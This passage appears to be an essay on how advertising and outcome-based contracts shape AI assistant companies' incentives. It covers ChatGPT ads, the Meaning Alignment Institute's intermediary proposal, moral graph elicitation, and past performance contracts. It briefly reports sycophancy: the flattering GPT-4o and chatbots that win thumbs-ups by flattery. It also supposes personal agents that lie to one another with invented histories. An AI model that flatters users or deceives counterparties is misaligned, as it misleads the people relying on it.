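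Even if ads run on separate software, the income from them can influence how OpenAI designs ChatGPT. Managers who decide how ChatGPT should handle shopping questions can see which kinds of conversation make money. A model that ended each answer by offering to compare brands would create another place for an ad, even if it never favoured an advertiser. OpenAI might add this behaviour because users seemed to like it, just as it released the flattering version of GPT-4o after training it partly on users' approval. I know of no evidence that this has happened, but the separation OpenAI describes would not prevent it.

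Outsiders could look for such changes by asking ChatGPT the same few hundred shopping questions shortly before and after ads arrive in a country, and counting how often it recommends companies that advertise there. Because new models also change the answers, they would have to ask the same questions at the same times in a country where advertising had not changed. OpenAI's expansion has created many opportunities for this comparison. In August it announced that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week, and by October they were in 89 countries. This test would detect crude favouritism, but could miss a small bias or one that affected every country at once.

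OpenAI is also testing a product in which a sponsor does influence the answers. In September it introduced Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by a business (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). This could help a person who wants to know whether a sofa will fit through her door. But she has just come from an assistant that was supposed to have no stake in her decision, and she may trust the agent in the same way. OpenAI could test this by asking users after the conversation who paid for the answers.

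### Limits on chatbot ads

Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot ads to minors. OpenAI already withholds ads from accounts that it knows or predicts belong to people under 18. The bill would prevent OpenAI from reversing this policy and hold its competitors to the same standard. The bill's effect would depend on how well companies can tell users' ages, since a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would still see ads.

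Adults can also be easy to exploit at particular moments. OpenAI says its system keeps ads out of emotionally vulnerable and sensitive conversations, but these are hard to identify. WeightWatchers is one of its advertisers, and a question about low-calorie dinners may come from someone who enjoys cooking or from someone with an eating disorder. OpenAI has good reason to be cautious while it is trying to win people's trust, but it will have less reason if it falls behind on its revenue goals. Its original promise about sensitive subjects covered only the test.

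Consent is another possible safeguard. When ads began in the United States, OpenAI used people's past chats to choose them. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes different terms, with OpenAI using only the current topic and a few details such as general location until the user agrees to more. Agreeing to personalised ads when asked is better evidence of a considered preference than failing to find the setting that turns them off. European regulators and consumer groups have argued with Meta for years about the same distinction.

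Banning ads for minors, limiting the number of ads and asking for consent would all affect who sees ads and how many, but would not test OpenAI's claim about its answers. Governments could require any chatbot company that sells advertising to withhold ads from a random group of users on any plan that carries them, and to let independent researchers compare the answers the two groups get and how long they stay. This would show whether advertisers influence individual replies and how much users mind the ads. It would miss a change the company made to everyone's answers because advertising made it profitable, since both groups would get the change, so researchers would also need to compare ChatGPT over time with assistants that carry no ads.

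## Market intermediaries that pay AI providers for results

A company that charges $20 a month for an AI assistant earns as much from a customer who gives up on French as from one who learns it, so keeping advertisers away from the assistant's answers doesn't give the company a reason to make them useful. In *Market Intermediaries* (2025), Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit research group, propose *outcome-based contracts*, which pay a supplier according to the customer's result rather than the service delivered. An AI agent would represent thousands of consumers at once. It would ask them what they hope to get from a product, negotiate a joint contract with the supplier, and pay according to how much the product helped.

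Klingefjord and Edelman think contracts that pay for results are rare because they require a benefit that people can count, a cheap way to check it, and two sides that know roughly the same amount. Few people can put a number on good advice the way an airline can count the hours its engines run. Asking people whether they benefited has also cost too much. A half-hour interview by someone paid $20 an hour would cost $10, or half a month's subscription, whereas a language model could hold the same conversation for very little.

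The agent would use these interviews in a system with five parts, which Klingefjord and Edelman illustrate with car repairs:

1. The *assessor* asks customers what they want, such as a car that lasts or one that looks good, and finds out later whether they got it.
2. The *bundler* groups customers with similar cars or needs and finds garages that suit them.
3. The *contract builder* sets a floor price, which a garage receives even if the repair disappoints, and a ceiling price for full success. Confident garages can offer a lower floor in return for a higher ceiling.
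4. The *central mechanism* chooses a garage for each group, using the garages' bids and past results.
5. *Working capital* covers the garages' costs until the results are known.

### A contract for an AI assistant

In a podcast interview (*The Jim Rutt Show's Transcript of EP 325*), Edelman imagined an intermediary that bundles 10,000 people who use Anthropic's Claude for learning or personal growth. It would offer to pay Anthropic more than it normally earns if the users made progress and less if they didn't. Anthropic could treat the group like any large business customer.

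Suppose the 10,000 members are learning languages, and after three months the assessor checks whether each member has reached a goal they set at the start. One company asks for $12 a month for each member who hasn't and $27 for each who has. A more cautious company asks for $17 and $23. The table uses these invented prices to compare each company's average monthly income per member with the income from a flat subscription.

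| Members who reach their goal | Flat subscription | Narrow contract ($17 to $23) | Wide contract ($12 to $27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $20 | $19.40 | $18.00 |
| 50% | $20 | $20.00 | $19.50 |
| 60% | $20 | $20.60 | $21.00 |
| 70% | $20 | $21.20 | $22.50 |

A company that expects to help 60 per cent of members does best with the wide contract, while one that expects to help 40 per cent does best by refusing both contracts and selling subscriptions. The intermediary can therefore learn from the bids what share of members each company expects to help, which it couldn't learn from a flat price.

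The contract also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose better lessons would raise the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent but cost $1 a month per member. Under a flat subscription, the company loses that dollar unless the lessons attract or keep customers. Under the narrow contract it earns an extra 60 cents, which doesn't cover the cost, and under the wide one it earns an extra $1.50. Even under the wide contract, the company receives $12 for a member who has forgotten her account. A floor of zero would fix that, but few companies would accept the risk.

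Pooling many learners makes the risk bearable. A company paid for a single learner gets either $12 or $27, depending partly on luck. Across 10,000 learners who each have a 60 per cent chance of success, luck typically moves the average payment by only about 7 cents, if their results are independent. The company would still need working capital while it waits for its money. If it received only the floor price at first, the intermediary would owe it about $270,000 by the three-month check.

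### Finding out what people value

Language learners can usually say what they want, but someone who asks an assistant for advice about her life may find this harder and may begin with a slogan. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe *moral graph elicitation*, a way to get past the slogan. Lowe is the former OpenAI employee who thought it was risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

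The method starts with a question that an AI might face, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should respond, and about meaningful choices the participant has made.
2. It asks what the participant paid attention to in making them, and sets aside anything that was only a means to an end. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is open is a practical matter, but whether they can talk intimately there reflects a value.
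3. It summarises what remains on a "values card".
4. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that situation. A program joins these judgments into a network, the *moral graph*, and looks for the values that people consider wisest.

In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Some people who first wanted the AI to quote the Bible turned out to care about the girl having mentors with more life experience. Values held by women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these women experts.

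Klingefjord and colleagues count participants' opinions about which values are wiser, rather than choosing the most popular values or, as Community Notes would, those on which opposing groups agree. They think those approaches would select "the fat middle of wisdom" and miss what some people have learned from experience. But a majority could also be wrong about which values are wiser. The researchers left resistance to sophisticated manipulation for later work. Their trial measured what people thought of the process but did not test whether an assistant built on the results gave them better advice.

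In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the moral graph as one of several "thick models of value", which specify what kind of thing counts as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which values people should hold. They argue that preference data alone can't do this. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the data look the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Preference rankings also leave out people's reasons, so a dispute about free speech looks like a difference in taste. And they treat shared customs, such as bowing to show respect, as private wants.

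Like Infante and colleagues, Edelman and colleagues object that preference purification relies on someone else's judgment of which choices to exclude. Thick models also depend on outside judgments, but at least make them explicit. Edelman and colleagues concede that these models are "still mostly theoretical".

Values cards are also an awkward basis for payment. Most people want an assistant for practical things, such as a working spreadsheet or a lower phone bill. A contract would have to count these, but the interviews set them aside as means to an end. The cards could help an assessor decide what to ask about, but they don't show how much an answer is worth in dollars.

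### The pilot

The institute planned to test an intermediary on the social lives of 200 people. An AI would interview each participant about unmet needs, then spend $100 on events and activities to meet those needs. An event's organisers could collect the money only if the participant reported a meaningful and positive experience. A control group would spend their own money as usual.

This comparison would favour the intermediary, because people are easier to please with a free evening than with one they paid for. Giving the control group $100 each to spend as they liked would be fairer. Another weakness, which the Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges in its funding appeal, is that 200 participants may not include the people who would try to game a larger scheme. One funder, Austin Chen, wrote that he would be more excited by a tool that 200 people were willing to pay for. That would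 be a harder test, especially if those people had to decide whether to renew after seeing their results.

By August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute was seeking testers for an app that suggested activities for friends, and it planned to introduce the contracts once the app worked well (*Looking for testers for a Social App*). Its later posts include no results from the pilot, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

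### Engines, patients and prisoners

Without results from the pilot, the best evidence comes from older outcome-based contracts. Rolls-Royce sells airlines engine maintenance under two kinds of contract. Under the traditional kind, the airline pays for parts and labour, so Rolls-Royce earns more when engines break down. Under "power by the hour", the airline pays for each hour the engine flies.

*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine, 2012) estimated that engines were 25 to 40 per cent more reliable under the hourly contracts. The gain seemed to come from more frequent scheduled maintenance and more careful work. Airlines chose their own contracts, so the researchers had to model that choice to estimate the effect. A 2009 draft put the gain at only 10 to 25 per cent, so it is more certain that reliability improved than by how much.

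Suppliers have been less keen on performance-based contracts than buyers have. The American Defense Department has required them since 2004, but most suppliers preferred traditional contracts, which earned them more (SupplyChainBrain's *Putting Performance-based Contracting to the Test*). An intermediary would need a very large group of consumers to have similar influence to the Defense Department.

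Another problem, seen in health care, is that suppliers can choose their customers. Guajardo and colleagues cite two 2003 studies of performance-based contracts. Lu and others found that the contracts led to more referrals and a better match between patients' illnesses and their treatment, but Shen found that such contracts gave nonprofit addiction clinics a reason to select less severe cases. A language-teaching company could similarly recruit people who already spoke some French.

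*Social impact bonds* offer one way to prevent this. Private investors pay for a social programme, and the government repays them only if it works. The first began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in England. Its evaluators counted reoffending among all the eligible men released, including those who refused help, so the charities involved couldn't improve their results by picking easier clients. Reoffending was about 9 per cent lower than in a comparison group, and the investors got their money back plus a modest return.

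A preschool programme in Utah shows the risk of paying for results measured against a wrong baseline. Goldman Sachs earned a payment for each child who had seemed likely to need special education but didn't. Only one of the first 110 children identified as likely to need it did, but critics said the screening test had greatly overstated how many would have needed it without the programme.

Some companies now charge for AI customer service by results. Intercom has charged 99 cents for each case its AI agent resolves. It counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms it or leaves without asking for more help, so a customer who gives up in frustration can count as a success. There seems to be no independent evaluation of how often that happens.

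### Paying for work that customers can't see

AI companies can profit at their customers' expense in several ways. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, note that charging by the amount of text rewards long-winded answers, while a flat subscription rewards answers that are cheap to produce. A company can also quietly send a question to a weaker model, and a customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether this happened or she was just unlucky (*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026)). *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) finds a similar problem with autonomous agents billed for the computing they use.

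Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen favour paying for performance. They note, for example, that Amazon's 2026 guidance to businesses includes paying an AI recruiter a set amount for each successful candidate it screens and another for each hire. But they warn that if a few companies come to dominate AI, only customers with enough market power may get such terms. This risk supports the case for pooling consumers.

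Checking the work costs money, so a buyer has to decide when it is worth doing. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), by Saig and colleagues, works out contracts under which the buyer checks more closely only when a first, cheap check suggests a need to. In one experiment, the buyer wanted an AI service to use GPT-4o instead of two cheaper models. The buyer could see an answer's length for free, but had to pay to compare its quality with that of a reference answer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid 3 cents for a long answer without checking it. The buyer checked short answers and paid 47 cents for those that compared well. Buyers did 14 per cent better than under the best simpler contract tested.

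The experiment treated each model's usual answer length as fixed, but a real company could earn the 3 cents by telling its cheapest model to write longer answers.

### When effort follows the measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest. Suppose ten engineers work on a language tutor, five on vocabulary and five on conversation. If learners need both, we might represent the benefit by multiplying the two numbers of engineers, which gives 5 × 5, or 25. A contract that pays for vocabulary scores could lead the company to hire four more engineers and put 12 on vocabulary and two on conversation. The 14 engineers would then produce a benefit of 12 × 2, or 24, which is less than the original ten produced.

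Klingefjord and Edelman cite Holmström and Milgrom in support of keeping measurement cheap, but a cheap measure is not enough if it misses something important. Flying hours are a good measure for engines because they capture most of what an airline wants. AI interviews could cover more than a vocabulary test, but they would still record what members say. A company can get more favorable answers by flattering members, just as a chatbot can earn more thumbs-ups by flattering users.

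Holmström and Milgrom's argument implies that incentives should be weaker where measurement is poor. An intermediary could use a wide gap between floor and ceiling for a tutor whose students sit an independent exam, and a narrow one for an assistant that gives personal advice. The narrow gap would limit what the contract could achieve in personal advice, where the institute most wants to change companies' behaviour.

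### Bad luck and dishonest answers

A supplier may do everything right and still get a bad result. A reader of the institute's proposal gave the example of a gym whose members don't go or don't train properly. Pooling evens out differences between members, but it doesn't protect against events that affect all of them. If the contract in the table covered job seekers instead, and a recession cut the share who found work from 60 to 40 per cent, the company would lose $3 a month per member.

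The intermediary could instead pay for the difference in success rates between members who got the service and a randomly chosen group who had to wait for it. A recession would affect both groups, and a misleading test like Utah's would skew both groups' results equally. If 1,000 of the 10,000 waited, the intermediary could measure the difference to within about 3 percentage points. But those 1,000 people would have to wait, and some would buy the service elsewhere.

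Members might also lie. Another commenter on the Meaning Alignment Institute's post asked what would stop people from giving bad feedback to get their money back. Members who pay a fixed fee get no refund for complaining. Even if the intermediary shared its savings among all 10,000 members, a false complaint that saved it $15 would earn each member only 0.15 cents.

Bribery is harder to prevent. The company gains $15 a month whenever a member reports success instead of failure, so it could offer her $5 for a good report and both would profit. Klingefjord and Edelman foresee garages bribing customers in this way. Members of a quadratic funding round can similarly collude to share somebody else's money. The intermediary could check a random sample of reports against evidence such as exam results, but it would have no such evidence for many of the benefits it wants to pay for.

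Honest members can also be wrong. The same reader pointed to a study by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which software developers thought AI tools had made them faster when they had become slower. Waiting before asking members would help with some mistakes, as it does with the hindsight ratings proposed for training chatbots, but not with those that people never discover.

### Who checks the intermediary

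To judge whether people are doing well, the intermediary would have to know a great deal about them. For the social pilot, the institute planned to collect information about participants' finances, the people close to them, and when they felt fulfilled. Advertisers would pay well for these records. The supplier doesn't need them, since it can calculate its bill from the share of members who reached their goals. But the supplier would probably want to be able to challenge that figure, and auditors would need to see at least some of the interviews.

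Klingefjord and Edelman want intermediaries to be audited nonprofits that compete for members and use transparent methods. But Klingefjord has told a funder that the institute plans a for-profit spin-off and wants to protect it from perverse incentives. In the podcast interview, Edelman said the danger his team thinks about most is concentration of power. He said they had several safeguards in mind but didn't know whether these would work.

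Competition may not keep assessments honest either. Members can easily compare fees but not how accurately intermediaries judge suppliers. An intermediary could attract popular suppliers by judging them leniently. The reader who asked about false feedback also pointed out that if an intermediary adopted a stricter measure, an AI company could threaten to leave, knowing that many members would rather keep their familiar assistant than stay with the intermediary.

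### One agent for each customer

People could instead use personal AI agents to bargain for them. Edelman and colleagues imagine agents that help users work out what they value and then act on it. A user who asks for help with "healthy living", for example, might turn out to care more about enjoying exercise than about improving test results. Such an agent could cancel forgotten subscriptions or switch the user to a better assistant without any supplier's agreement.

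Klingefjord and Edelman doubt that it could negotiate better contracts, because Google has no reason to manage a billion different ones worth $20 each. Administrative cost alone is a weak objection, since Google could use AI to handle those contracts cheaply. But Google would still lose only $20 if one customer left, and a single customer's result depends too much on luck to show whether the product was good.

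Personal agents may also lie to one another. Edelman gave the example of someone who rents out a venue near Berlin and would charge less to a group that teaches sustainable farming. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, replied that other customers' agents could invent a history of such workshops, complete with fake websites. Edelman agreed that people would need ways to vouch for one another, but said many other researchers were already working on them. An intermediary would have an advantage because it could deal with the same groups repeatedly and check what they had done.

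One reader of the proposal suggested that the two kinds of agent could work together, with personal agents negotiating with intermediaries and intermediaries with suppliers. A member's own agent could interview her and report only whether she had reached her goal, so the intermediary would learn much less about her. Her agent would need to come from a different company than the product it was judging.
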